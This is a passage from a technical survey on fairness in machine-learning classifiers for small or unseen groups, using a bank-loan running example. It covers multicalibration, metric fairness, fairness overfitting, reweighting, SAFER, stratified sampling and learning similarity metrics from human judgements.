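For multicalibration, an average error of η within a group of share p counts as only pη, so the bank must set ε = pη to keep the error within the group below η. For a group of 1% and an error of 0.1, ε is 0.001, and the rate for growing lists gives a sample size of a billion people. The table repeats the calculation for other group sizes, without constants or logarithmic factors. The last column uses Hoeffding's inequality to show roughly how many random applicants the bank would need to estimate one group's average prediction error to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

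| Group's share of the population | ε needed for an error of 0.1 within the group | Growing list (ε⁻³) | Fixed list (ε⁻²) | Check of one group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 1 million | 10,000 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 1 billion | 1 million | 18,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 1 trillion | 100 million | 180,000 |

This rate implies that a billion people are enough, but nobody has shown that protecting a single group of 1% requires that many. The lower bound applies to the hardest lists and populations, and the weighted measure is stricter than the bank wants because it also limits the error for large groups to 0.001. The numbers in the last column are much lower because they cover only one group's average, rather than every predicted value in every group.

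Some measures weight groups by size implicitly. Němeček and colleagues compare a group's share of approved applicants with its share of refused ones. If a bank approves half of all applicants but refuses everyone in a group of 1%, the group makes up 0% of those approved and 2% of those refused, a difference of only two percentage points. They prove that this difference equals the subgroup-fairness measure divided by the product of the overall approval and refusal rates, so the worst-treated group is the same under both measures.

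Removing the weights causes other problems. In *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sort people into clusters and want every subgroup to be spread across the clusters in the same proportions as everyone else. A subgroup with one member always falls entirely in one cluster, so without weights its gap would stay large under every assignment. They therefore weight by size and leave out subgroups with no members in the data, which add nothing to the measured gap. Němeček and colleagues describe an alternative that compares ratios of rates and fills in sparse groups with a prior assumption, but with many attributes, the assumption largely determines the result.

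*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues, protects only subgroups with enough members in the sample, because fairness measured on a handful of people is a poor estimate of fairness in the population. It adds every group defined by a single attribute to the list, so members of a tiny subgroup are still protected as women or as immigrants. But good treatment of other women can offset bad treatment of that subgroup when fairness is measured for women as a whole.

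Metric multifairness applies the same slack τ to a set with 0.1% of pairs as to one with 50%, without shrinking a set's violation in this way. However, small sets require more data, and the theorem gives no guarantee for sets below the minimum size.

### Why the list cannot include every group

These methods directly protect a group only if the recorded features describe it, the list includes it, and it is large enough. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may mean little if the data contain too few members of a community, or too few attributes to identify its creditworthy members. An unlisted group can still get some protection if it makes up much of a listed set. If the average difference in output over a set is at most 0.15, it is at most 0.3 over any half of the set. For a group that makes up only a tenth of the set, the limit is 1.5, which is too high to protect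 anyone.

Kearns and colleagues argue that if the list contained every group, any imperfect classifier would be unfair, because the people it misjudges are also a group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then assembles a group of people who did better than predicted. The learner may have underestimated their chances, or they may have been lucky. A predictor would have to be essentially perfect to be calibrated for every such group, and a small sample is not enough to learn such a predictor.

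For metric fairness, the problem is that the metric is unknown. Suppose experts have judged a million of the 500 billion pairs of people in a town, and nobody knows anything about the remaining distances. If the classifier gives clearly different probabilities to the two people in many of the unjudged pairs, those pairs form a large set in which every distance could be zero, as far as the bank knows. The bank could rule out such unfairness only with a classifier that treats nearly everyone the same.

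Rothblum and Yona assume that the metric is known for every pair, so the impossibility argument about unjudged pairs does not apply to them, and they can protect large groups without a list. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum describe approximate metric fairness as stricter than their own condition because it aims to protect every large enough group.

A list can still catch unfairness that approximate metric fairness misses. In the earlier example with 20 kinds of loan, the bank refused a whole minority and approved everyone else. Suppose the list includes the set of all pairs of one minority and one majority applicant who want the same kind of loan. The average distance in that set is 0 and the average difference in output is 1, so the violation is as large as possible. The set holds 0.45% of pairs, so by the formula, about 370,000 judged pairs would be enough for a list of a million sets. A bank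 that knows the metric can enforce both conditions. The list then covers cases like this one, and the limit on unfair pairs covers some large groups that nobody thought to list.

The foreign-history applicants are too few for the limit on unfair pairs to protect them, but including them in a fixed list of groups could. γ is a share of the pairs that the experts judge, and Kim, Reingold and Rothblum point out that a regulator can choose how to draw those pairs. If one judged pair in ten compares a foreign-history applicant with a domestic applicant who has a similar score, that set of comparisons needs about 17,000 judged pairs instead of 9 million. But the regulator must already know that the group exists and be able to find its members.

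## Gaps measured in trained models and training methods meant to close them

The sample sizes in these theorems must be large enough for the worst classifier on the worst population. Experiments with trained models show how large the fairness gap is in more ordinary cases. Most of them measure group fairness by comparing approval or error rates between named groups, first on the training data and then on new people. The results apply to metric fairness only by analogy. Both kinds of unfairness are hard to estimate from a few members of a group, but metric fairness concerns pairs of people rather than averages.

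### Models that fit every training label

A large neural network can predict every outcome in its training data correctly. Suppose a bank wants its classifier to make mistakes equally often on applicants with domestic and foreign credit histories, and its 1,000 training applicants include 20 with a foreign history. If the network is right about all 1,000, its error rate is 0% in both groups, so it meets the bank's requirement and any penalty for unequal errors is zero. On new applicants, it might be wrong about 10% of those with a domestic history and 30% of those with a foreign one, and the bank would have seen no sign of this gap in the training data.

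In *Improving fairness generalization through a sample-robust optimization method*, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) looked for classifiers that remain fair however many people are removed from the training data. For equalised odds, which requires equal rates of wrongful approval and wrongful refusal across groups, the only classifiers that pass this test are right about everyone in the training data, wrong about everyone, or make the same decision for everyone. They note that perfect accuracy on training data usually indicates overfitting, so this strictest version of the test favours models that are likely to do badly on new people.

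Other definitions are harder to satisfy in this way. A network that fits every label approves exactly the training applicants who repaid, so approval rates differ between groups whenever repayment rates do. Many such networks also violate metric fairness. If two training applicants have scores of 0.60 and 0.61, and only one of them repaid, the network gives them probabilities of 1 and 0, a difference that exceeds their distance of 0.01 by 0.99.

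### How the gap depends on the amount of data

*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* reports experiments on COMPAS and Adult. For each training size n, the researchers drew 21 sets of 2n people and randomly split each set into training and test halves 50 times, so each result averages 1,050 runs. They measured the difference in the model's average output between two groups, such as men and women, on both halves.

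On COMPAS, ordinary training and three fairness methods all gave less fair results on the test half than on the training half, especially with little data. Compared with ordinary training, some fairness methods narrowed this gap slightly, while others widened it, in some cases doubling it.

These methods can widen the gap between training and test results and still make decisions fairer. Suppose ordinary training gives a difference of 10 percentage points on the training half and 12 on the test half, while a fairness penalty gives 2 and 6. The penalty doubles the gap from 2 points to 4, but it halves the unfairness that new people face, from 12 points to 6. The bank would be wrong only if it expected the 2-point difference on the training half to hold for new people.

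Part of the gap also comes from noise in the test half. If a classifier approves exactly half of each group in the population, and the test half contains 125 people from each group, the two approval rates in the test half will differ by about five points on average. A penalty can remove such chance differences only from the training half.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports a more recent experiment on artificial data with one large group and 34 small ones. In loan terms, the fairness goal is to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group. The researchers built the data so that a simple decision rule approves 85% of creditworthy applicants in the large group but only 70% in 24 of the small ones. They compared ordinary training with a method that penalises every group's squared gap. The table gives the average gap between a small group and everyone else, in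 percentage points.

| Creditworthy members in training data (average) | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | Penalised, training | Penalised, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18.5 | 20.0 | 9.5 | 16.3 |
| 34 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 6.4 | 9.9 |
| 204 | 13.4 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 9.8 |

For the smallest groups, the penalty reduced the gap by 9.0 points on the training data but by only 3.7 points on new people. For the largest of the small groups, the reductions were 4.6 and 3.9 points. When a group has very few members in the training data, the model can reduce the gap measured there by changing its decision about one or two of them, which does little for anyone else in the group.

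The gaps measured on test data are inflated for the smallest groups because the researchers count gaps in either direction as positive. For a group with six creditworthy members, a true gap of 15 points appears as about 19 points on average, and a group of that size with no true gap would still show about 12 points.

### Bounds on the gap for small groups

*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* also proves an upper bound on the average gap. For two groups with n₀ and n₁ members among n training examples, it is

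gap ≤ √(n·I/2) · [1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)].

The term I is the mutual information between the trained model and the features and group memberships of the people in the training data. It measures how much someone could learn about these people by examining the model. If the model does not depend on the data, both I and the gap are zero.

With 500 people in each group, the term in square brackets is 0.0040. With 990 in one group and 10 in the other, it is 0.0843, about 21 times as large. If I = 1, the bound is 8.9 percentage points for the equal groups and 189 for the unequal ones. The second bound is useless because two approval rates cannot differ by more than 100 points.

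The bound exaggerates the effect of unequal group sizes. For a classifier fixed in advance, the sampling error in the difference between two approval rates is only about five times as large with groups of 990 and 10 people as with two groups of 500. The proof assumes that replacing any of the 1,000 people could shift the small group's average, but a replacement can do so only if the old or new person belongs to that group.

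For equalised odds, the researchers split each group by outcome, and the term in brackets becomes 2/(c + 2), where c is the smallest of the four counts. If only two of the ten foreign-history applicants defaulted, the term is 0.5, however many domestic applicants the bank has.

The "+ 2" prevents division by zero when a group has no members. The measure of unfairness includes the same adjustment, so it gives an absent group an approval rate of zero. If the bank approves half of its domestic applicants and has no foreign-history applicants in its data, the measured difference is about 50 percentage points, regardless of how the classifier would treat foreign-history applicants.

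*PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* gives a bound in which each group's own size determines its contribution. It applies to a classifier that the bank draws at random from a distribution it has learnt. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true difference between two groups is at most the difference in the sample plus, for each group,

√([K + ln(4√m/δ)] / (2m)),

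where m is the group's size in the sample. K measures how far the learnt distribution has moved from one that the bank chose before seeing the data. With K = 10 and 95% confidence, the two terms add up to 26 percentage points for groups of 500 and 500, and to 98 points for groups of 990 and 10. If a group has no members, the formula divides by zero and there is no guarantee.

This formula generalises a 2020 result, and the paper also proves a tighter one. It extends the guarantee to classifiers that take a weighted vote instead of drawing at random. A learning algorithm can minimise the bounds on error and unfairness directly, so the finished classifier has its own guarantee. Data from only a handful of people still provide limited evidence.

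Both bounds require the model to retain little about its training data, which fairness does not ensure. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* distinguishes what a model reveals about the sensitive attributes of people in its training data from what it reveals about those attributes and their other features together. A model may reveal almost nothing about the sensitive attributes but a great deal about the other features. Carrying a measured difference in approval rates over to the population requires limiting what the model reveals about both together.

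The paper also shows that the information adds up when a developer reuses the same data. Suppose a bank retrains its model 20 times on 1,000 people, and each new version reveals at most 0.5 units of information beyond what the earlier ones did, for a total of at most 10 units. By the paper's basic inequality, an average measured on these people, such as an approval rate, can then differ from its population value by up to 7.3 percentage points on average. Using the data again to decide when to stop training can also add to the total.

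### Checking fairness on other data during training

If fairness on the training data is misleading, the bank could measure it on other people while it trains. Ferry and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Cotter and colleagues (2018), which splits the data in two and works like the game between an auditor and a learner described earlier:

1. The learner adjusts the classifier on the first half of the data, to reduce its errors plus a penalty for each unfair difference.
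2. The auditor measures the differences on the second half and raises the penalties for those that are too large.
3. The two repeat these steps.

This solves the problem of the network that fits every training label, because the network makes errors on the second half and the penalties are no longer zero. However, it leaves fewer people to train on.

Splitting the data can make the problem worse for a small group. As before, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no foreign-history applicants. If the bank uses 500 people for training and 500 for the fairness check, the chance that the check contains none rises to 61%. If the sample's only foreign-history applicant is in the fairness check, the auditor can raise the penalty, but the learner has no such applicant in its training data to reduce it on. The chance that both halves contain at least one is only 15%.

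Ferry and colleagues avoid the split by checking fairness on subsets of the training data. They first ask how many people one must remove to make a fair classifier look unfair. Suppose the bank approves exactly half of each group and allows a difference of 10 percentage points. With 500 people in each group, one must remove at least 84 people to exceed the limit. With 990 people in one group and 10 in the other, removing two approved members of the small group is enough, because its approval rate falls from 5 in 10 to 3 in 8. An integer program can find this number for any classifier, usually in a fraction of a second.

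Training a classifier to stay fair after every such removal is slow, so Ferry and colleagues propose a shortcut. The bank draws some random subsets of its training data and accepts a classifier only if it is fair on the full data and on each subset. They report that this improves fairness on new data across several datasets and definitions of fairness, with little extra computation in one of the two learning algorithms they adapted.

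The shortcut suits large groups. If a group has only ten people, a random half of the data contains about five of them, and their approval rate typically differs from the whole group's by about 17 points. With a limit of 10 points and 30 subsets, a classifier that approves half of each group would almost certainly fail at least once. To pass, the bank might have to approve nearly everyone or nearly no one. The subsets also can't include any group that is missing from the training data.

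### Giving more weight to people the model treats badly

Other methods change how much weight each person gets in training. Ferry and colleagues cite Sagawa and colleagues (2020), who minimise the largest error among a list of groups instead of the average error. The algorithm measures each group's loss, gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, updates the model and repeats.

This prevents the model from improving its average by doing worse on a small group, but it adds no information about that group. If ten people out of 1,000 receive half of the total weight, a weighted average over the whole sample is about as precise as an ordinary average over 40 people. A network that fits every training label is again a problem, because its training error is zero in every group and there is no worst group to improve.

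*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* tests a simpler kind of reweighting, which draws half of each training batch from each group. The table shows the difference in average output between men and women on COMPAS test data, in percentage points. DiffDP penalises this difference directly. HSIC and Prejudice Remover each penalise a different measure of statistical dependence on the sensitive attribute.

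| Method | 250 people, ordinary batches | 250 people, balanced | 2,500 people, ordinary batches | 2,500 people, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| HSIC | 10.1 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Prejudice Remover | 12.8 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 12.6 |

The improvement is tenfold in only some entries, although the paper describes it as consistently tenfold. With 2,500 people, balancing reduced the difference by a factor of 12 for HSIC but by only 7% for Prejudice Remover.

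Balancing probably both reduced overfitting and made the penalty more effective on the training data. Without balancing, HSIC's result hardly changed when the researchers used ten times as much data, whereas a gap due to overfitting should have shrunk. The table therefore doesn't show that balancing works mainly by reducing overfitting.

The lowest figure, 0.3 points, also suggests that the model's outputs varied little from person to person, which would make it fair but not much use for telling people apart. If the outputs had a standard deviation of 0.2 within each of two equal groups, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.6 points on 2,500 test people, even for a perfectly fair model.

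Some methods do not need a list of groups. One from Duchi and colleagues (2020), mentioned by Ferry and colleagues, minimises the error on the worst-treated part of the population above a chosen size. If that size is 10%, the algorithm concentrates on the tenth of the training data where the model does worst. This can protect a group that nobody has named, provided its members are in the data.

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, train one model to sort people into groups that the algorithm finds itself, and a separate classifier for each group. They aim for each group to do at least as well with its own classifier as with a shared one or another group's. Their original objective gives every group equal weight by dividing by the group's size. This makes training unstable when a group is small, so they divide by the size of the whole sample instead.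 A group that makes up 0.1% of the sample then gets only a thousandth of the total weight.

None of these methods can help a group that is absent from the sample, because a weight of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. In the loan formula, v has no effect on any training applicant's loss, so it stays arbitrary under every reweighting. If the model that sorts people into groups in Cai and colleagues' method also has a weight on the flag, the training data does not determine that weight either, so a foreign-history applicant could be assigned any of the classifiers.

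### Training on imaginary neighbours

To reach people outside the sample, a method has to change the training examples rather than reweight them. Ferry and colleagues describe an approach by Chuang and Mroueh (2021) that creates artificial people by blending the features of members of two groups. During training, a penalty discourages the model's outputs from changing as the blend shifts from one group to the other. This still requires members of both groups in the training data, because otherwise there is nothing to blend.

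Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) instead use the similarity metric, in a method called SenSR (sensitive subspace robustness). For each training applicant, the algorithm searches for an imaginary applicant who is close under the metric, has the same outcome, and gets the worst prediction from the current classifier. It then adjusts the classifier to do better on the imaginary applicants and repeats the search. A limit on the average distance between the real and imaginary applicants keeps them similar.

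The loan formula shows why this can protect a group with no members in the sample. Suppose v is −0.4 and the metric depends only on the repayment score. A domestic applicant who repaid and has a score of 0.6 gets a loan probability of 0.7. An imaginary applicant with the same score but a foreign history is at distance zero from the real one and gets a probability of 0.3. The logarithmic loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome) is 0.36 for the real applicant and 1.20 for the imaginary one. The algorithm therefore trains on the imaginary applicant, which raises v.

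If v is above zero, the imaginary foreign-history twins of applicants who defaulted get too high a probability of a loan, and training on them lowers v. If the search can change only the flag, the worst-case loss is smallest when v is exactly zero, even though no real applicant in the data has a foreign history.

The method can also correct for a known flaw in the records. Suppose the regulator decides, as in the earlier example, that a foreign-history applicant with a score of 0.5 is as good a risk as a domestic applicant with a score of 0.7. The imaginary twin of a domestic applicant now has a foreign history and a score 0.2 lower. The same argument then gives v = 0.1, the fair value.

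The protection depends on the metric. If the metric puts foreign-history applicants at distance 1 from everyone in the sample, and the limit on the average distance is 0.01, the algorithm can turn at most 1% of the applicants into members of the group. If the metric is wrong about the group, training will enforce the mistake. The imaginary applicants are also assigned the outcomes of real ones, so the method assumes that people who are alike under the metric are equally likely to repay. Unlike the earlier certificates, this training does not prove that the finished classifier is fair. In a large network, the search may miss the imaginary applicant who gets the worst prediction.

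### Penalising only differences that chance cannot explain

In the experiment with 34 small groups, penalising every gap meant partly fitting noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes SAFER, a method that tries to avoid this by penalising a gap only to the extent that chance cannot explain it.

The method starts from a measure called the significant excess. For each group, the bank calculates the gap between that group and everyone else, with a 95% confidence interval. The significant excess is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. For example, a gap of 15 points has an excess of 5 points if the margin of error is 10 points, and an excess of zero if the margin is 20.

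During training, SAFER uses a smooth approximation to this measure. It compares each gap with a threshold that depends on the strength of the evidence, and the penalty fades rapidly below that threshold. A gap five points below the threshold receives less than 1% of the correction applied to a gap well above it. A second, much weaker penalty applies to all groups so that training does not stall as large gaps shrink towards the threshold.

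The threshold matters most when there is little evidence of unfairness. On German Credit, an ordinary model had a statistically significant gap in an average of only 0.3 of 31 groups. SAFER kept the average logarithmic loss at about 0.53 over a wide range of penalty strengths. Without the threshold, training removed differences that were mostly noise, which raised the loss to 0.69, the same as giving everyone a probability of 50%.

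On Adult, the researchers trained on data from 4,522 people in about 228 overlapping groups, most of them small. They compared methods at settings that at least halved the average significant excess on test data. SAFER had a loss of 0.383, and the penalty on every gap had a loss of 0.411. The comparison favours SAFER, though, because SAFER is designed to reduce the average significant excess, and the gaps of very small groups hardly count in that measure.

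The experiment with artificial data is more informative because its results also include the raw gaps. At a similar loss, SAFER reduced the average test gap of the smallest groups to 12.9 points, compared with 16.3 for the penalty on every gap. The researchers call their evidence for the threshold's benefit here directional, since differences between the methods were not statistically significant at matched accuracy.

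The method largely ignores small groups but helped them more, probably because the researchers gave all 24 disadvantaged groups the same kind of disadvantage and hid group membership from the model. When the model's treatment of the larger disadvantaged groups improved, where the evidence was strong, the smallest ones benefited too. A small group with a disadvantage that the larger groups don't share would not benefit in this way.

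The paper also measured how often a group's data is sufficient to detect a gap. When the true gap was 15 points, an ordinary model's measured gap passed the significance threshold for 9% of groups designed to have 5 creditworthy members, 52% of those with 30, and 95% of those with 120. If foreign-history applicants are 0.1% of the population and half of them repay, the bank would need about 240,000 applicants in total to expect 120 creditworthy ones with foreign histories.

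One alternative is to penalise a standard test statistic, the gap divided by its estimated standard error. This can give tiny groups far too much influence. If a model approves all three creditworthy members of a group, the estimated standard error of the group's approval rate is zero, and the statistic can become very large. On Adult, groups with this problem were 2.7% of the total but accounted for 99% of the penalty. SAFER uses a likelihood-ratio statistic, which does not divide by an estimated error that can shrink to zero.

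SAFER leaves out groups with fewer than two members, so it does nothing for a group absent from the data. For a group that is present but tiny, it usually withholds most of the correction, even if the unfairness is real. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend treating such a group as unresolved, not as fairly treated. For suspected harm to a group too small to test, they suggest examining how the decision procedure works, which features it uses, and how group membership could affect the outcome.

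## Collecting more people and more similarity judgements

When the training data contain too little evidence about a small group, the direct remedy is to collect more. A bank can gather records of more applicants and ask people for more judgements about which applicants are alike.

### Drawing a set number from each group

Drawing a larger random sample is an inefficient way to reach a small group. One in a thousand applicants has a foreign credit history, so the bank needs about 100,000 random applicants to get 100 of them. In general, collecting k members of a group with population share p takes about k/p random draws. The other 99,900 applicants reveal little about the group, and the bank has to lend to each of them to learn whether they repay.

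Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing a set number of people from each group. With 100 foreign-history applicants and 900 domestic ones, the bank has as many members of the small group as in the random sample of 100,000. The factor 1/p disappears if the bank has a list of the small group's members to draw from. If it has to find them among ordinary applications, it still has to read about 100,000 files, but it needs repayment outcomes for only 1,000 people.

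A stratified sample distorts the population, so the bank has to reweight it to estimate overall averages, but the distortion helps with metric fairness. Suppose half of the sample has a foreign history. If the bank treats this group arbitrarily compared with everyone else, up to half of all pairs in the sample are unfair, compared with 0.2% in a random sample. Rothblum and Yona's guarantee can then rule out this worst case with a much larger slack in α. With a slack of 0.05 in γ, the version with sharper constants requires about 7,000 people, instead of 435 million in a random sample.

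Collecting more people works for groups that someone has named, but intersections of groups soon become too numerous to sample. Fifteen yes-or-no attributes give 2^15, or 32,768, groups, and sampling 100 people from each would require 3,276,800 people. Each further attribute doubles that total. Some combinations may have no members anywhere, and for these Balashankar and Lees recommend turning to individual fairness and human intervention.

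### Searching a dataset for gaps

The bank can look for gaps in its data before deciding whom to recruit. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2019) gives a method for finding combinations of attributes shared by fewer than a chosen number of people. In a combination, each yes-or-no attribute can be yes, no or unspecified, so 15 attributes give 3^15, or about 14.3 million, combinations.

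The search doesn't have to count every combination, because a narrower group can never have more members than a broader one that contains it. Suppose the minimum is 100 people, and a dataset of 10,000 applicants includes ten with a foreign history. Every narrower group of foreign-history applicants must also have fewer than 100 people. The search can therefore skip counting about 4.8 million combinations, a third of the total, and report only the broadest group.

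The bank can fill the gaps with fewer people than it would need if it recruited for each gap separately, because each person belongs to many groups at once. Suppose the bank wants 100 people for every combination of two attributes, such as renters with a foreign history. There are 420 such combinations, and each person belongs to 105 of them. 400 people are enough if the bank recruits 25 from each of 16 well-chosen profiles. But those 400 people cover only 16 of the 32,768 full intersections. The bank could not detect from them a problem that affects only older women who rent and have a foreign history, unless one of the chosen profiles happened to belong to that group.

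### How much the extra people help

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's error as the sum of three parts. One shrinks as the group's own sample grows, one shrinks as the whole sample grows, and one stays fixed. To see how the parts interact, suppose the error for foreign-history applicants is

0.10 + 0.5/√n_g + 0.5/√n,

where n_g is the number of them in the sample and n is the number of people overall. With 25 of them among 10,000 people, the error is 20.5%. Adding 75 more foreign-history applicants lowers it to about 15.5%. Adding 75 domestic applicants instead lowers it by only about 0.002 percentage points. These constants are invented, and a group that closely resembles everyone else would gain more from other people's data.

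Collecting more people may not remove all of the difference in error between groups. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), whom Balashankar and Lees cite in support of collecting more data, divide that difference into bias, variance and noise. More people reduce the variance. If foreign records leave out information that predicts repayment, the remaining error is noise, and the bank needs better records rather than more applicants. If the model is too simple to fit the group, the error is bias, and the bank needs a different model.

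Adaptive sampling uses early results to decide whom to sample next. Balashankar and Lees describe a theory of this kind, by Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017), for learning across k groups. A simplified version has three steps:

1. The bank draws equally from all the groups and trains a classifier until its average error across them is at most half the target.
2. It tests the classifier on each group. At least half of the groups must meet the target, because otherwise the average would be too high.
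3. It sets those groups aside and repeats the process with the rest, so 100 groups take at most seven rounds.

Training a separate classifier for each of k groups requires a number of examples proportional to d·k, where d is the VC dimension of the classifiers. Sharing data across groups reduces this to d + k, apart from logarithmic factors. With d = 108 and k = 100, d·k is 10,800 and d + k is 208. However, the bound for a single shared classifier includes a factor of about 21 for 100 groups, which removes much of the saving. The theory also assumes that one classifier in the class can be right about every group, and it concerns accuracy rather than metric fairness. The bank still has to name the groups and sample from each.

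### Inventing people for an empty group

When a group has no members in the data, the bank can generate synthetic ones, but it has to infer their features and outcomes from other groups. Suppose the repayment rate is 80% for domestic homeowners, 70% for domestic renters and 85% for foreign-history homeowners. A generator that always subtracts ten points for renting would give foreign-history renters a rate of 75%. If their true rate is 90%, the classifier learns the wrong rate, and testing it on more synthetic people from the same generator won't reveal the error.

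Synthetic people can still help enforce a rule the bank already accepts. For example, copying domestic applicants and changing only the flag for foreign history teaches a classifier to ignore the flag, much as SenSR does with its imaginary applicants. But the copies add no evidence about how real members of the group repay.

### Learning the metric from human judgements

If nobody can write down the similarity metric, someone has to learn it from judgements about particular people, so metric fairness also depends on this second sample. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes asking a fair-minded expert, called an arbiter, for these judgements. Questions such as "how far apart are these two applicants, from 0 to 1?" are hard to answer consistently, so Ilvento mostly uses easier ones such as "is applicant a closer to b or to c?"

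The method starts from one reference person, r. The arbiter can sort 1,000 applicants by their distance from r in fewer than 10,000 easy comparisons. The bank then needs numerical answers to find where in this order the distance passes 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. Finding each of these 19 boundaries by repeated halving takes about ten questions, or about 190 in total. Asking for the distance between every pair of applicants would take 499,500 numerical answers.

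The learned distance between two applicants x and y is then |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|. By the triangle inequality, this is never larger than the true distance, apart from rounding, so a classifier that is metric-fair under the learned distances is also metric-fair under the true ones. Underestimating distances can reduce accuracy, though. If x and y are both 0.3 from r, their learned distance is zero, so the classifier must treat them alike even though their true distance could be as large as 0.6.

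Adding reference people reduces this problem, because the bank can use the largest of the distances they give. But a randomly chosen set serves common types of people best. Suppose the bank wants a 95% chance that everyone with at least a share b of the population close to them also has a reference person nearby. Ilvento's formula, ln(1/(0.05b))/b, gives about 155 reference people for b = 4% and about 9,900 for b = 0.1%. Covering a small group unlike everyone else therefore takes thousands of reference people, each with a separate set of comparisons.

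To extend the metric to new people, Ilvento trains classifiers that predict whether someone is within a given distance of each reference person. The learned metric may overestimate the distance for a small share ε of random pairs, so it has the same weakness as approximate metric fairness. Pairs of one foreign-history and one domestic applicant make up only 0.2% of all pairs, so with ε = 1% the metric could overestimate the distance for every one of them. A classifier could then be exactly fair under the learned metric and still discriminate against the whole foreign-history group.

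*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) describes two methods for learning a metric from people's judgements of which examples are comparable. The first, FACE, takes a group of comparable examples, finds the directions in which they differ most, and removes those directions from the metric. The second, EXPLORE, takes pairs labelled comparable or not comparable and fits a metric that makes the labels likely.

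Collecting more examples does not make up for choosing them badly. If comparable people also differ in ways that matter for the decision, FACE removes some relevant information. Its error bound has one part that shrinks with more examples and one that does not. If irrelevant differences have 11 times the variance of everything else, the part that does not shrink is 0.1. If they have only twice the variance, it is 1, which makes the bound useless.

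Jung and colleagues avoid learning a metric by imposing people's judgements directly on the classifier. The judgements need not agree with one another or fit any distance function. Jung and colleagues limit the average violation, weighting each violation by the share of judges who object. If only one of 43 judges objects when the bank refuses all foreign-history applicants and approves everyone else, the violations add about 0.00002 to the average.

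A judge can object only to pairs that the bank presents. Among 1,000 random pairs, about two compare a foreign-history applicant with a domestic one. If scores are spread evenly, there is a 68% chance that no such pair among the 1,000 has scores within 0.1 of each other.

### Learning only from "is i more like j or k?"

A method from May 2026, in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, uses only the easier kind of question and allows mistaken answers. It assumes that the squared distance between two people has the form

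d²(x, x') = (x − x')ᵀ K (x − x'),

where K is a table of weights for the features and their combinations. The arbiter is more likely to choose the closer person when the two distances differ more. If the squared distances are 0.5 and 1.5, the arbiter names the closer person 73% of the time.

The algorithm first makes a rough estimate of all the distances and derives a starting value for K from them. It then adjusts K step by step to make the observed answers more likely. The adjustment needs a good starting value because it may otherwise converge slowly or settle on a poor estimate of K. Under the theorem's assumptions, the error in K after T steps with n people is at most a constant times e^(−T) + 1/n.

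The researchers simulated the arbiter's answers by choosing a random K and generating answers from their own model. They then trained neural networks to be fair under the metric they recovered, and measured how much each network's loss rose when they replaced people with similar people whom it predicted badly. On five datasets, including records of credit-card defaults, the results under the recovered and true metrics differed by 0.14% to 0.60%. This shows that the algorithm works when its model of the arbiter is correct. The experiments did not test human answers, and an average over everyone could hide an error about a small group.

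The number of questions is also impractical. In the synthetic tests, the researchers used 120 people and included each possible question with probability one half, giving about 840,000 answers. At ten seconds each, an arbiter would need about 2,300 hours. Fewer answers may be enough, but the theorem also assumes that the bank asks a constant share of all possible questions, and the number of possible questions grows with the cube of n.

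A small group can have little effect even on the starting value, because the algorithm calculates it without the 10% of people with the largest feature values. Later steps include them. But if nobody in the sample has a foreign history, no answer depends on the flag's weight in K. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the data vary enough in every direction to affect the comparisons.

### Where a learned metric puts a missing group

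The flag's weight in the metric is as arbitrary as v was in the loan formula, and different methods set it differently. Suppose the bank gives FACE a set of comparable applicants who all have domestic histories. They never differ on the flag, so FACE does not remove it, and it keeps its full weight of 1. A foreign-history applicant is then at distance 1 from an otherwise identical domestic applicant. The loan formula with v = −0.4 gives them probabilities 0.4 apart and passes as exactly fair.

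EXPLORE adjusts its weights step by step, so the flag's weight stays at its starting value. If that value is zero, a foreign history doesn't affect the metric, and v must be zero too. That protects the group if equal scores mean equal risk, but not if foreign records leave out some repayments.

Mukherjee and colleagues observed a related failure with real data. They learned metrics for word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, by treating 1,200 popular baby names as comparable. They tested seven racist, sexist or ageist associations, such as the one between African-American names and unpleasant words. EXPLORE and the best version of FACE each removed five. But no version removed the association of mathematics with male terms and the arts with female terms. On a standardised scale, its strength fell from 1.50 to 1.34 with EXPLORE and to 1.16 with the best version of FACE.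 Comparisons of names had not given the metrics enough information about other gendered words, and the researchers suggest adding comparable gender terms to the examples.

Another approach is to use a few judgements to predict similarities for people whom nobody has judged. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks, such as those linking users of a website. Its algorithm alternates between training a model on the known similarities and predicting which other pairs are similar. With few judgements, an existing prediction method proposed similarity links almost only between people who already had one, and gave all other pairs a probability of 0.5, so the algorithm also adds some links at random. In a network of 10,000 people, 1,000 random links would include about two between a group of ten and everyone else, and these might join people who are not alike.

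A bank can get more useful evidence by asking an arbiter about imaginary people, such as whether two applicants who differ only in where they have their credit history deserve equal treatment. The sample doesn't have to include anyone with a foreign credit history, but someone has to think of the foreign-history flag, and the arbiter has to know what foreign records leave out.

### Gerrymandering through the metric

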